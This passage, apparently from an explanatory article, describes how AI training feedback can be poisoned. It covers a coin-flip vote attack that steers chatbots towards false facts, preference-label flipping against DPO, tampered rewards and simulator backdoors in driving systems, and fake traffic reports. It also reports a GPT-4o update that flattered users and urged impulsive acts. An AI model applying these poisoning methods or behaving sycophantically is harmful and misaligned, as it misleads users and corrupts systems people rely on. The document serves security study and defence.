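- Some uses, such as romantic role-play, have a very different ratio of positive to negative reactions from others, such as making images. A reward model can score well by recognising the use and ignoring the quality of the answer.
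- Reward models put too much weight on how happy the user already was before the latest answer.

The team now uses predicted reactions only to help choose examples for supervised training. Its reinforcement learning relies on comparisons by trained annotators, but those can fail too. The twelfth version of the model beat its predecessor in 70.7% of the reward model's comparisons on user conversations, yet one measure of how much people used the characters fell by 2.9%. The engineers concluded that they had trained the model to give responses that the reward model couldn't score reliably, and afterwards treated a win rate above 65% as a warning.

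The best-known case of this kind is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes worse effects, such as endorsing users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

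Among other changes, the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and the votes probably made the flattery worse. Because several changes were released at once, this account can't establish how much the votes contributed.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because a trial with a small group of users had gone well. Such trials count thumbs-up votes, among other measures. If people vote for agreeable answers, that preference distorts both the training and the trial meant to detect its effects.

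### One user's votes

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), mostly at MIT, asked in *LLM Hypnosis* what a single hostile user could achieve with only prompts and votes. Such a user can't write the chatbot's answers and can only reward what it has already said. The researchers found that an attacker can get around this by asking the chatbot to flip a coin and reply with a true statement on heads and a false one on tails. The attacker then upvotes the false reply and downvotes the true one.

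For example, the false statement might be that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle. In a stronger version of the attack, the prompt ends with the question whose answer the attacker wants to change, "What is a wag?" When the researchers gave GPT-5 the coin-flip prompt, it produced the false statement 43% of the time, so the prompt can work on recent commercial models.

The training experiments used small open models with about 7 billion parameters. The dataset had 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 (10%) came from the attacker. Most experiments used KTO, a method related to DPO that learns from votes on single answers instead of comparisons. After training, the researchers asked the model to choose between a true statement and a false one.

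Before the attack, the model chose the false statement about the invented animal 5% of the time. Afterwards it did so 51% of the time, or 65% when the attacker's prompts had included the question. For false financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. The model also chose insecure code that skips the check that a website is genuine 53% of the time. Scores on general knowledge tests hardly changed, so an operator who ran only standard tests would not have noticed the attack.

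Guessing between two options gives 50%, so the results of 51% and 53% show that the attack removed the model's preference for the right answer. The results of 65% and 80.7% show that it made the model prefer the wrong one.

Results were mixed on open questions, which are closer to ordinary use. The model wrote the insecure code in 60% of its solutions. But when asked about the invented animal or the news, it gave its normal answers, even when 40% of 5,000 votes were hostile. In a preliminary test with 5,000 hostile votes out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. By contrast, an attacker who could write training examples directly made the model repeat the falsehood in 93% of open answers. Being unable to write the answers therefore seriously limits an attacker who wants to plant a new fact, but matters much less for encouraging a bad habit the model already has.

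The attack was also much weaker against DPO. Hillel and colleagues report 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open ones, although they describe the effect as comparable.

Most differences between this training and a commercial system's favour the attacker. Meta's Love reward model learned from a million examples, and two other rewards outweighed it. Companies may also filter votes in ways that outsiders can't test. But a large volume of data may protect a model less than it seems to. When the researchers mixed 100 hostile votes about financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. They suggest that votes on other subjects do little to cancel a consistent message about one subject, as happened in the example with 14 labels to 6.

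Meta's procedure also magnifies rare reactions, including those from hostile users. The engineers raised the share of messages with a heart from 0.1% in real use to 10% in the training data, so a message with a heart was about 110 times as likely to enter the dataset as one without.

This attack is not possible in some kinds of training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that when a rule checks the answers, as it can for many math problems, training uses no outside preference labels. The rule provides this protection, although the paper credits GRPO, the training method discussed earlier for recommenders. Meta's AI characters also learn with GRPO, but their rewards come from people's comparisons.

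### Choosing which stored labels to flip

An insider or a data supplier may be able to edit a finished dataset. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) work out how few labels such an attacker would need to flip to make DPO learn a target policy. Their theory covers log-linear policies, in which each answer's score is a weighted sum of numerical features.

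During training, each comparison pulls the model's weights in some direction. Yang and colleagues show that flipping a comparison's label changes that pull by β times the difference between the two answers' features, and that this amount is the same at every stage of training. The attacker can therefore calculate the effect of every flip in advance, then look for the smallest set of flips that together exactly cancel the honest labels' pull away from the target.

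If the two answers' features in the earlier example differ by 1 and the initial policy favours neither, each label pulls the policy with strength β/2 towards the answer it marks as better. The honest labels' combined pull towards *a* is (14 − 6) × β/2 = 4β. Flipping a label from *a* to the other answer reduces this pull by β, so four flips produce a tie and a fifth reverses the preference, the same result as counting the labels.

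In general, if *g* is the clean labels' total pull at the target policy, the attacker must flip at least

$$\frac{\lVert g \rVert}{2\beta}$$

labels to reach the target exactly. This is only a minimum: it gives two for the example, where a tie takes four. The researchers also prove conditions under which no attack with a given number of flips can work. Broadly, the dataset is safe if single comparisons have little pull and point in different directions, so that a few flips can't add up to much.

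A larger dataset should normally take more flipped labels to corrupt, because it has more honest labels to counteract the attack. But only labels that bear on the attacker's subject counteract it. If the target policy differs from the honest one on a single rare topic, the attacker needs few flips, however large the rest of the dataset is. This would explain the finding that 100 votes were enough among 10,000.

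Finding the smallest set of flips is computationally hard in general, so Yang and colleagues offer two approximate methods. In a test on 50 comparisons from the public Stanford Human Preferences dataset, they chose seven labels, calculated the target that flipping them would produce, and gave the methods only the target. Both found the same seven labels in under a second. The resulting policy was 0.224 away from the clean one and 0.012 away from the target. However, the researchers knew that seven flips could reach the target because they had built it that way. An attacker with a particular harmful policy in mind can't be sure that any set of flips would produce it, and seven flips were 14% of the labels in this test. For a neural network, the effect of a flip also changes during training, which makes an attack harder to plan.

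*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), by the same researchers, proposes a defence for cases where the defender can put an upper limit *K* on the number of hostile flips. The method drops the *K* comparisons whose flips would have the largest effect, without trying to identify the false labels. The researchers prove a limit on how far the resulting policy can be from one trained on clean data.

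That limit is loose for subjects with few labels. In the rare-topic example, suppose there are 20 labels among 10,000, *K* is 10, and the answers all differ by the same amount. If no other labels bear on the topic, the guarantee allows its reward gap to move by about 6, seven times the honest gap of 0.85. The defence therefore protects the chatbot's average behaviour better than its answers on an obscure subject, which may be an attacker's only target.

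### Telling disagreement from attack

Labels alone can't show why raters chose them. Six raters who sincerely prefer *b* leave the same records as six who were paid to choose it. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking raters the same question again later, or in different words, and giving less weight to those whose answers change. This would remove a good deal of noise, but an attacker following a script may answer more consistently than any other rater.

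Another common approach is to remove raters who often disagree with the consensus. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested such a filter from the social network X. Volunteers on X write notes correcting misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. An algorithm publishes notes that raters with opposing views find helpful. The algorithm ranks notes rather than training a chatbot, but it also needs a way to identify trustworthy raters.

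The researchers ran X's published code on 20,000 simulated notes and 10,750 simulated raters, some of whom deliberately voted down helpful notes. The filter removed most of these bad raters while they were rare. When they made up about 12% of all raters and always misbehaved, every note that appeared was unhelpful. By then the bad raters had shifted the consensus, so they no longer stood out. They didn't have to coordinate to do this. Groups that did coordinate could suppress notes of their choice with 5% to 20% of the raters.

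Honest bias also made the system worse. In simulations based on realistic rating patterns, more than 40% of helpful notes went unpublished even with no bad raters, and the share was higher when people preferred to rate notes from their own side.

Filters like this also discard the labels of honest minorities. Suppose the 20 labels concern a joke about a religion, and the six raters who object to it are the only ones who belong to that religion. Training on all 20 labels already favours the joke, with a reward gap of 0.85. If a filter removes the six as outliers, the vote becomes 14 to 0, and the Bradley–Terry formula has no finite answer because a larger gap always fits the labels better. The chatbot would learn that the joke is fine and that nobody disagrees. Keeping the six labels preserves the evidence of disagreement, though it doesn't settle whether the chatbot should tell the joke.

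How people vote is usually better evidence of an attack than what they vote for. The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* asks the model hundreds of times to choose at random between two set statements and always rewards the same one, which few honest users would do. An operator could look for that pattern without judging anyone's opinions. However, attackers could vary their wording, and Hillel and colleagues found that varied prompts worked at least as well. A cap on each account's influence also treats dissenters and attackers alike, provided attackers can't easily open more accounts.

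Developers can also choose which questions to let raters decide. They can check for themselves whether a share index fell by 9% or whether a program verifies a website's identity, so they don't need to count upvotes on those questions. No such check exists for whether a joke is offensive, so developers still have to rely on raters whose motives they don't know.

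## Tampered sensors and rewards in self-driving cars

Whether a car has hit something isn't a matter of opinion, so developers of driving systems rely mainly on measurements instead of raters. They combine several measurements into one reward, for example

$$r = w_1\,(\text{progress}) - w_2\,(\text{collision}) - w_3\,(\text{lane error}) - w_4\,(\text{gap error}) - w_5\,(\text{jerk})$$

The engineers choose the weights *w*. Lane error is the car's distance from the centre of the lane, gap error is the difference between the actual and ideal distance to the car ahead, and jerk is how abruptly the acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a rough ride.

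Published rewards follow this pattern but use different terms. *PerlAD* (2026) combines collision, lane-keeping, progress and distance terms. *Apollo World* (2026) also penalises passing too close to obstacles and departing from the recorded driving. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an NVIDIA model that explains its driving decisions in words. The model's reward for the planned path depends on collisions, jerk and closeness to the path an expert drove, and a separate AI model grades the explanation.

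An attacker could also do serious harm by deleting one term from a reward, without adding any false numbers. *AXE* (2026) describes a planner that rates possible paths on collision avoidance, staying on the road, progress and similarity to human driving. Its training labels don't include the colour of traffic lights, so it can drive through a red one. This omission wasn't malicious, and the developers disclosed it.

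### Where the measurements come from

The same term can come from very different places, depending on where the system trains.

| Part of the reward | In a simulator | From real driving |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Exact position of the simulated car | Satellite positioning, wheel speed and maps |
| Collision | The simulator's own collision signal | Obstacles detected by cameras, radar or lidar |
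| Lane position | Stored road layout | Cameras and maps |
| Gap to the car ahead | Exact positions of both cars | Radar, lidar or cameras |
| Comfort | Simulated motion | Motion sensors in the car |

A simulator can compute rewards without sensors such as lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, because it already stores every object's position. *Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, takes its collision and off-road signals directly from the GPUDrive simulator. An attacker would have to change the simulator's code or data to falsify those signals, because the lasers or paint that might fool a real sensor would not affect them.

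People supply some of the feedback too. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems that learn from moments when a human driver took over. One of them turns these moments into comparisons like those raters make for chatbots. A dishonest test driver could mistrain such a system by taking over when nothing was wrong. Other researchers have derived driving rewards from people's physiological reactions and brain signals.

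Engineers usually set the weights of the reward terms by hand, and Yang and colleagues warn that a policy may raise its total score by exploiting an easy term without driving better overall, which would be reward hacking. The possibility of reward hacking also makes tampering harder to spot, since an engineer who sees a strange trade-off between speed and caution may blame the weights.

### Cars receive tested updates

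Waymo, whose robotaxis have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, trains its policy with reinforcement learning. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two learning loops. In the inner loop, the policy practises in a simulator and receives rewards and penalties, with help from the Critic, a model that judges its driving. In the outer loop, the Critic finds poor driving in records of real trips. Waymo then generates better alternatives, trains the policy on them and tests the result in the simulator. It installs the new version in its cars only after a safety review.

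Waymo applies twelve acceptance criteria before it releases safety-relevant software updates, according to its *Safe to Deploy* (2025). It also uses feedback from riders, but its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes this feedback as a way to find things to improve, which is less direct than using it as a reward.

Other developers also avoid running reinforcement learning on real roads. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo-R1 on recorded driving before testing it in a simulator and then in a car. The *AXE* planner trained on 1,761 scenes in AlpaSim, an open-source simulator that reconstructs scenes from recorded drives. *X-World 1.6* (2026) describes training in a simulator that uses a neural network to generate the camera images a car would see. Its developers' road testers reported that the resulting policy drove better.

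None of these accounts describes a car that changes its own policy on the road. Yang and colleagues find that developers mostly use takeovers and other signals from the road offline, as a fixed dataset for one round of training. Someone who fools a sensor on a passing robotaxi may cause a crash, but this is a test-time attack. To poison the policy, the false reading has to be recorded, survive any filtering, and affect the next round of training.

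Developers also limit how far reinforcement learning can move a policy away from the one they started with, which usually learned by imitating human drivers. They subtract a penalty, with strength β, that grows as the two policies diverge. In a one-step problem, the best policy under this penalty is

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

where π_ref is the starting policy. A false bonus δ therefore multiplies an action's odds against any other action by e^(δ/β). With β = 0.3, the value in *Apollo World*, a false bonus of 0.3 multiplies the odds by 2.7. With β = 0.02, as in *AXE*, the same bonus would multiply them by more than three million. This doesn't show that one system is safer than the other, because a bonus of 0.3 may be large on one system's reward scale and small on the other's. But the penalty protects against false rewards only if they are small compared with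 β.

### A false distance to the car ahead

Suppose a car is learning how closely to follow another at 25 metres per second, or 90 km/h. Its reward is highest when the measured gap *m* is 30 metres:

$$r = -(m-30)^2$$

An attacker makes the sensor used for the reward overstate the gap by 10 metres. When the true gap is *g*, the reward becomes −(g + 10 − 30)², or −(g − 20)², which is highest at 20 metres. If the car still observes the true gap, it learns to keep a gap of 20 metres. This leaves 0.8 seconds between the cars instead of 1.2.

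After the attack ends, the car still keeps a distance of 20 metres, because that is now its policy. It will do so until engineers retrain it with untampered rewards.

The result is different if the same false reading feeds both the car's observations and its reward. When the true gap is 20 metres, the sensor reads 30, and the car receives the highest reward. The car learns the correct rule, to hold a reading of 30 metres, and follows too closely only because the reading is wrong. Once the sensor is accurate again, the true gap returns to 30 metres.

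In a third case, only the sensor reading is false. The untampered reward is highest at a true gap of 30 metres, which the sensor measures as 40, so the car learns to keep the reading at 40.

| What reads 10 m too long in training | Reading the car learns to hold | True gap during the attack | True gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the reward | 20 m | 20 m | 20 m |
| Both view and reward | 30 m | 20 m | 30 m |
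| Only the view | 40 m | 30 m | 40 m |

An attacker who can falsify only what the car sees would instead make the gap look 10 metres shorter than it is. The car would keep a safe gap throughout training, then shorten it to 20 metres once the attack stopped.

The missing 10 metres can cause a collision. Suppose the car in front brakes hard, slowing by 8 metres per second every second. The car behind starts braking half a second later and slows by only 6, because it is heavier or has worse tyres. It travels about 65 metres before stopping, while the front car travels 39. If the gap was 30 metres, the car behind stops about 4 metres short of the front car, but if the gap was 20 metres, it hits the front car.

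Some real systems resemble the second row of the table. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes a navigation robot whose collision penalty comes from its current depth-camera image. Rewards in simulators are closer to the first row, because the policy sees generated camera images while separate code calculates the reward from exact positions. An attacker can therefore falsify the reward without changing the images. A car that drives by camera but trains on distances measured by lidar would have the same weakness.

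The attacker can shorten the gap by falsifying only some of the readings. If a share ε of the readings are *b* metres too long, the average reward is highest at a true gap of 30 − ε*b* metres. Making 10% of the readings 10 metres too long therefore shortens the learned gap by only 1 metre, but making 1% of them 1,000 metres too long shortens it by the full 10, because squaring the error gives extreme readings so much weight. A simple check would catch readings that long, since automotive lidar has a range of roughly 200 metres. To shorten the gap by 10 metres with false readings below that limit, the attacker would need to falsify about 6% of all readings.

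A full driving reward would also make larger changes harder to teach. If the attacker tried to teach the car to follow at 5 metres, the car would crash often in training, and the untampered collision penalties would outweigh the false bonus. Crashes are much rarer at 20 metres, so the penalties protect less against that change.

### Rewriting stored rewards

*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) studies an attacker who changes the rewards in a finished dataset but not the recorded states or actions. The attacker sees every record and knows exactly how the learner will use them.

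The learner in Ma and colleagues' study first uses the records to estimate how the world responds to its actions and what reward each action brings. It then calculates the best policy for this estimated world. The attacker looks for the smallest change to the rewards that makes the learner choose the target policy. Ma and colleagues prove that such a change exists for any target policy if the learner stores a separate estimate for every state and action.

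They also prove limits on its size. Let Δ be the largest value gap the attacker must overturn, plus a small safety margin. The largest change to any one reward in the cheapest attack then lies between

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{2}\,\Delta \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1+\gamma}{2}\,\Delta$$

These are the same factors as in the thresholds for attacks on online learners.

This learner averages the rewards for each state and action. As with stored bandit data, the averages based on the fewest records take the least tampering to shift. In driving, these would be the averages for near-crashes and other rare situations.

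The driving experiment used a simulated vehicle described by its position and speed in two dimensions. The learner controlled the force on the vehicle and had 400 records of random movement, covering 40 simulated seconds. Its reward was higher near the point (0, 0), so with unaltered data it learned to drive there. The attacker wanted the vehicle to stop at (0, 1) instead.

The attack made the learner adopt exactly the policy the attacker had chosen. The total change to the rewards was 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the original rewards, both measured as the square root of the sum of squares. A typical reward of about 5.6 therefore changed by less than 0.04, or about 0.65%.

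These small changes were enough because this learner summarises all 400 rewards in a simple formula, whose graph is shaped like a bowl with the destination at its lowest point. Slight changes in a consistent direction tilt the bowl and move that point. Ma and colleagues also tested a grid with two possible goals, where they diverted the learner to the more distant one by changing the rewards by a total of 0.38, compared with a total of 11.09 for the original rewards.

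The vehicle had no road, traffic or cameras, and its learner was far simpler than a neural network, so the 0.65% is weak evidence of how much an attacker would need to change in a real system. The attacker could also edit a finished list of rewards, which is a poor match for current practice. In *Alpamayo-R1* and *Apollo World*, the policy proposes new behaviour during training and a program scores it immediately, so no such list exists. The attacker would have to alter the scoring program or the recordings it relies on, such as the expert's path.

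An attacker who falsifies a few recordings may affect training more than their number suggests. *Alpamayo-R1* saves computing time by favouring examples where the reward disagrees most with the model's own preferences, and adds a similar number of random ones. A falsified recording could well produce that kind of disagreement. Suppose 700 of 700,000 recordings (0.1%) are false. If the engineers picked the 7,000 with the most disagreement, including all the false ones, and added 7,000 at random, 5% of the selected recordings would be false. NVIDIA has not tested this, and the disagreement would also make the false recordings easier for a human inspector to find.

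### Driving the wrong way in Duckietown

Duckietown is a platform for research and teaching in which small, cheap robots drive around a model town. It has a simulator that comes with a ready-made reward. *Robust Reinforcement Learning-based Autonomous Driving Agent for Simulation and Real World* (2020) used a slightly modified version, which applies when the robot is in the right-hand lane:

$$r = 10 \times \text{speed} \times \text{direction} - 100 \times \text{distance} + 400 \times \text{collision}$$

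Direction is 1 when the robot points along the lane and −1 when it points the opposite way. Distance is measured from the lane's centre, and the collision term is zero or negative. At a speed of 0.3, a robot in the centre of the lane earns 3 for driving the right way and −3 for driving the wrong way. An attacker who adds a little over 6 to the reward whenever the robot faces the wrong way would make driving the wrong way earn more.

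Hosseini, Houti and Qadir (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Navigation on Duckietown Platform*, showed that tampering with rewards can have this effect on a neural network that drives from camera images. They trained it in the Duckietown simulator with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that *AXE* and *Apollo World* also use. Their attacker controls the training environment, as a dishonest simulator supplier would. According to Duckietown's summary of the study, tampering with the rewards made the robot drive against the direction of the road. A separate attack altered the images and made it drive in circles.

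The study adds to Ma and colleagues' result because its learner is a neural network that has to handle images. But the attack would be unlikely to get past a carmaker's checks, since any test drive would expose a robot that goes the wrong way down every road. Hosseini and colleagues left tests on a physical robot to future work. The fault might well have carried over, since the 2020 researchers had already trained policies in the simulator and run them on real Duckietown robots.

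### How realistic the attacks are

Researchers have tested far more attacks on trained driving systems than on the training process. Demontis and colleagues list 14 attacks on driving and related traffic systems, of which only three happen during training. One is Ma and colleagues' attack, and the other two plant backdoors.

Some attacks on finished systems show that an outsider can mislead a sensor without touching it. Besides the patterns painted on streets, Demontis and colleagues describe a printed sticker that stopped a robot from grasping objects. If a camera also supplied rewards during training, similar tricks could falsify them. However, the experiments show only that the camera can be fooled. None of them tested whether false readings, once collected as training data, would change the retrained policy.

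Large false readings can also be harmless. *Robustness of Reinforcement-Learning-Based Autonomous Driving to Adversarial Inputs* (He, Zhao and Mori) describes an attack that falsified the position and angle readings of a trained car in a racing simulator, always in the direction most likely to cause a crash. The attack almost never worked because the car could choose only five steering angles, and the false readings rarely changed its choice. Attacks that directly changed the steering to an adjacent angle succeeded 60% to 78% of the time. Cars with continuous steering lack the protection that fixed angles gave this one.

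Demontis and colleagues are sceptical about how much the published attacks show about real cars, partly because the experiments rely heavily on simulators, probably due to the cost of a self-driving car. Only a few attacks use changes that someone could make in the physical world, and only a minority work without inside knowledge of the system. The experiments also tend to leave out sensor noise, calibration errors, delays and bad weather, any of which could weaken an attack. Poisoning a car through its sensors on the road is even more doubtful, because the developers described here don't let their cars learn there.

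### Simulators, records and updates

These objections apply much less to an attacker inside the supply chain. An employee of a simulator company doesn't have to aim a laser from the roadside, and rain doesn't affect their attack. They may also know how the reward works, which few outsiders do.

Many developers may rely on the same simulator. *AXE* used AlpaSim for training, and NVIDIA used it to test Alpamayo-R1. AlpaSim is open source, so anyone can inspect its code. That makes an obvious change risky for an attacker, but a subtle one could reach every team that downloads the simulator. Checking only the reward code wouldn't be enough to rule out a backdoor like the one in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, which came from changes to how the simulated world behaved.

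A developer who trains and tests in the same simulator may not notice that it has been tampered with. In the following-distance example, the simulator could report a gap of 30 metres in both training and testing, and only an independent measurement would reveal that the gap was 20. Developers also compare their simulators with the road. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that the self-driving company Waabi gives its simulator a "realism score" of 99.7%, based on how similarly its system drives in simulation and in reality. Such a comparison could still miss a backdoor, because the policy could drive identically in both until it met the trigger.

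Waymo warns that without a good Critic, its driving system could end up "grading its own homework". But the driving system, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same underlying model. If corrupted data caused that model to misjudge distances in fog, for example, all three might make the same mistake. This would resemble the case where one sensor supplies both an agent's observations and its reward, except that the false reading would never stop. Waymo's road tests and its separate onboard check of every planned path might still catch the error.

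Attackers can also tamper with the data that cars record on the road, although one car contributes little to a large dataset. It would be more effective to corrupt the software that labels the recordings or to target situations with few records. Other possible routes are other vehicles and training that several cars share, as in connected traffic.

Software updates can spread an undetected poisoned policy across a company's whole fleet, whereas a human driver's bad habit affects only one car. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, so a situation that arises once in a million miles would occur several times a week across the fleet. A 10,000-mile test drive would have about a 1% chance of encountering it.

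## False reports in connected traffic

Connected vehicles send messages about their position, speed and planned movements to one another and to roadside equipment. Engineers hope to use these messages to coordinate close convoys, merging and the order in which vehicles cross a junction, but Demontis and colleagues warn that this cooperation also gives attackers new ways to interfere. Someone who owns a connected car is a legitimate participant and can send false messages without breaking into anyone's computer.

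### Cars that pose as ten cars

A learned traffic signal uses the queues it detects to decide which direction gets a green light. If a junction has no sensors, the signal can count messages from approaching cars instead. Digital certificates are meant to show that each message comes from a real vehicle, but a car that carries several certificates can pose as several cars.

Qu, Tang and Ma (2021), in *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles*, simulated 493 vehicles on Monaco's road network, which has 30 junctions with signals. They picked 30 vehicles at random to collude. Each colluder could report itself as anything from zero to ten vehicles. The colluders used reinforcement learning to learn what to report, without information about how the signals were controlled. Their reward rose as their waiting time fell.

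| What each colluder reported | Colluders' average wait | Other vehicles' average wait |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle (honest) | 15.3 s | 25.3 s |
| Always ten vehicles | 1.95 s | 37.6 s |
| A number chosen by the learned policy | 1.15 s | 40.9 s |

The learned policy cut the colluders' waiting time by 92.5%. Their journeys became 14 seconds shorter on average, while everyone else's became 16 seconds longer, although that increase varied widely between runs. In total, the colluders saved about seven minutes and the other 463 vehicles lost about two hours.

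Qu and colleagues recommend stricter certificates, automatic detection of unusual reports and frequent updates to the signals' policy. They argue that updates would help because colluders might need a year or more of real driving to learn an effective attack. But their results weaken this argument, since colluders who always claimed to be ten vehicles got most of the benefit without learning anything.

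A single attacker can do similar damage at one junction. In *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026) simulated a real four-way junction in Cologne. The average wait was 5.3 seconds under its learned controller and 38.9 seconds under fixed timings. The attacker could add up to ten phantom vehicles to each of the two lanes on their own approach. The attack cut the average wait there from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds and raised it on the other three approaches from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds. An attacker who knew nothing about the controller and always reported the maximum did at least as much damage as one who had trained a copy of it.

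The victims are drivers on the other approaches, who would probably give little thought to an extra 12 seconds at a red light. The operator has a better chance of noticing, because the average wait across the network almost tripled to 15.4 seconds. But even with 20 phantom vehicles per lane, the average wait was 27.2 seconds, still well below the wait under the old fixed timings, so an operator who compared the new system only with the old one might be satisfied with it.

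### If the reports were also the reward

Both studies test attacks on a controller that has finished learning (test-time attacks), so the traffic signals return to normal once the false reports stop. Saleh and colleagues calculate rewards from the true state of the simulated traffic. A city that relied on vehicles' reports might have to calculate rewards from those reports, and a controller that kept learning would then learn from the false ones.

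Suppose eight cars are waiting on a main road and three on a side street. One of the three sends data reporting ten cars in its place, so the side street appears to have 12. The controller loses one point for every car it leaves at a red light.

| Green light for | True reward | Reward calculated from reports |
|---|---|---|
| Main road | −3 | −12 |
| Side street | −8 | −8 |

The false report makes the controller choose the side street. If the controller received the true reward, further training could teach it to discount long queues reported from there. If the reward were calculated from the reports, further training would reinforce the mistake.

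As with the false distance to the car ahead, the mistake would outlast the attack if the controller took its reward from the reports but saw the real queues another way, for example through a camera. It would not outlast the attack if the controller got both the queue lengths and its reward from the reports.

The reports would also hide much of the harm. Suppose cars with a green light wait 5 seconds and those with a red light wait 20. Without the attack, the main road gets the green light and the average wait is 9.1 seconds. The attack raises the true average to 15.9 seconds, but the nine phantom cars appear to wait 5 seconds each, which lowers the reported average to 11.0.

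The reward in the Cologne study would be harder to falsify because it measures improvement over each ten-second interval:

$$r = \frac{W_{\text{before}} - W_{\text{after}}}{200} + \frac{Q_{\text{before}} - Q_{\text{after}}}{40}$$

Here *W* adds up how long the first car in each lane has waited, in seconds, and *Q* is the total number of queuing vehicles. An attacker who always reported ten extra vehicles would add ten to both values of *Q*, and the subtraction would cancel the extra ten. The attack would still falsify the controller's queue counts, but not its reward. To falsify the reward as well, the attacker would have to make the phantom vehicles disappear when the light turned green and build up again when it turned red, as a real queue does.

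### A traffic-smoothing car with a hidden trigger

Dense traffic can stop and start in waves without any accident or obstacle, because each driver reacts slightly late and then brakes harder than the driver ahead. One automated car that drives smoothly can reduce these waves along the whole line. In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) planted a backdoor in such a car.

Their main test road was a simulated single-lane ring, 230 metres long, with 21 vehicles. The automated car's reward depends on the speeds of all the vehicles:

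$$r = \left[1 - \frac{\text{typical gap from desired speed}}{\text{desired speed}}\right]^+ + \left[1 - \frac{\text{typical change in speed}}{\text{largest possible change}}\right]^+$$

"Typical" means the root mean square (the square root of the average squared value), and the plus signs mean that a bracket with a negative value counts as zero. The reward therefore reaches its maximum of 2 when every vehicle travels steadily at the desired speed. The clean controller removed the waves in about 50 seconds and kept the traffic moving at about 3.8 metres per second, or 14 km/h.

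The attacker does not change this reward. They retrain a trained controller on 80,000 ordinary examples and 800 malicious ones, then supply it to the victim. Each malicious example pairs a traffic situation with a harmful acceleration. The attacker needs a position in the supply chain to do this, but afterwards only an ordinary car driving in front of the automated one is needed to set off the backdoor. The trigger is a particular combination of the two cars' speeds and the distance between them.

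To cause congestion, the attacker slowed to 3.64 metres per second while the automated car was 13.45 metres behind and travelling at 3.99 metres per second. The clean controller would have accelerated slightly, but the backdoored one braked sharply. Five seconds later, a second combination of speeds and distance made it accelerate again. Traffic waves returned within about 20 seconds, and some vehicles stopped completely.

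To cause a crash, the attacker slowed to about 2.2 metres per second when the automated car was 2.17 metres behind and travelling at 3.99 metres per second. The clean controller braked hard in this situation, which would eliminate the difference in speed within about half a metre. The backdoored controller accelerated, and the automated car hit the attacker's car a second later. It crashed in all 20 simulations with different starting conditions. Without the trigger, the backdoored controller earned an average total reward of 468.2, compared with 469.2 for the clean controller.

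The researchers also tried the crash attack on a two-lane ring with 21 vehicles in each lane, where the automated car calms traffic in both lanes by switching between them. The car crashed again, blocking one lane and starting waves in the other. They tested the congestion attack only on the single-lane ring.

The crash would injure or delay people. The attacker's motive could be an insurance claim, since many countries hold the driver behind responsible. Everyone would notice the crash but might blame poor driving software unless investigators looked for a backdoor. Congestion would be harder to trace because the waves travel backwards, away from the attacker. Two published detection methods failed to separate the malicious examples from the ordinary ones. However, a trigger made of ordinary speeds and distances could occur by chance, so a backdoored car might crash during testing with no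 attacker nearby.

As described earlier, changing rewards can also plant a backdoor. On a real road, an attacker might do this to a smoothing car that was still learning, because the car would probably rely on distant vehicles to report their speeds. If all 21 vehicles were travelling at the desired speed and one falsely reported that it had stopped, the first part of the reward would fall from 1 to 0.78. An attacker who sent that report whenever the automated car drove smoothly would penalise the behaviour its designers wanted. Wang, Sarkar and colleagues did not test this.

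### How one car's update enters the average

Cars could also learn together without sharing their recordings. In federated learning, each car uses its own experience to calculate an update to the shared policy, and sends only that update to a server. The server combines the updates and sends the new policy back to every car. A hostile car can calculate its update from false rewards or invent the update.

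Suppose five cars propose changes to one number that controls how hard a car brakes when the vehicle ahead slows down. Four honest cars propose +0.9, +1.0, +1.1 and +1.2, and a hostile car proposes −20. The mean is −3.16, so all five cars learn to brake less. The median, the middle value, is +1.0. No matter what the hostile car proposes, the median stays between 1.0 and 1.1.

The median gives less protection when honest cars disagree, as they may after driving in different traffic. If they propose −1, 0, 2 and 5, the hostile car can move the median anywhere between 0 and 2. A policy also contains many such numbers (over 130,000 in the experiments described next), and an attacker can push each one slightly in a harmful direction.

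### A filter for hostile updates

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning*, propose a defence called SecApp. They assume that the attacker controls some of the vehicles and knows every honest update as well as the server's method of combining them. The server doesn't know which vehicles are hostile, or how many there are. In each round of training, it does the following:

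1. It keeps an update as a candidate only if more than half of all the updates lie within a set distance of it.
2. It picks the candidate closest to the candidates' average as the central update.
3. It measures how far the central update is from the previous round's result, and rejects any update that is more than λ times as far from that result.
4. It averages the updates that remain.

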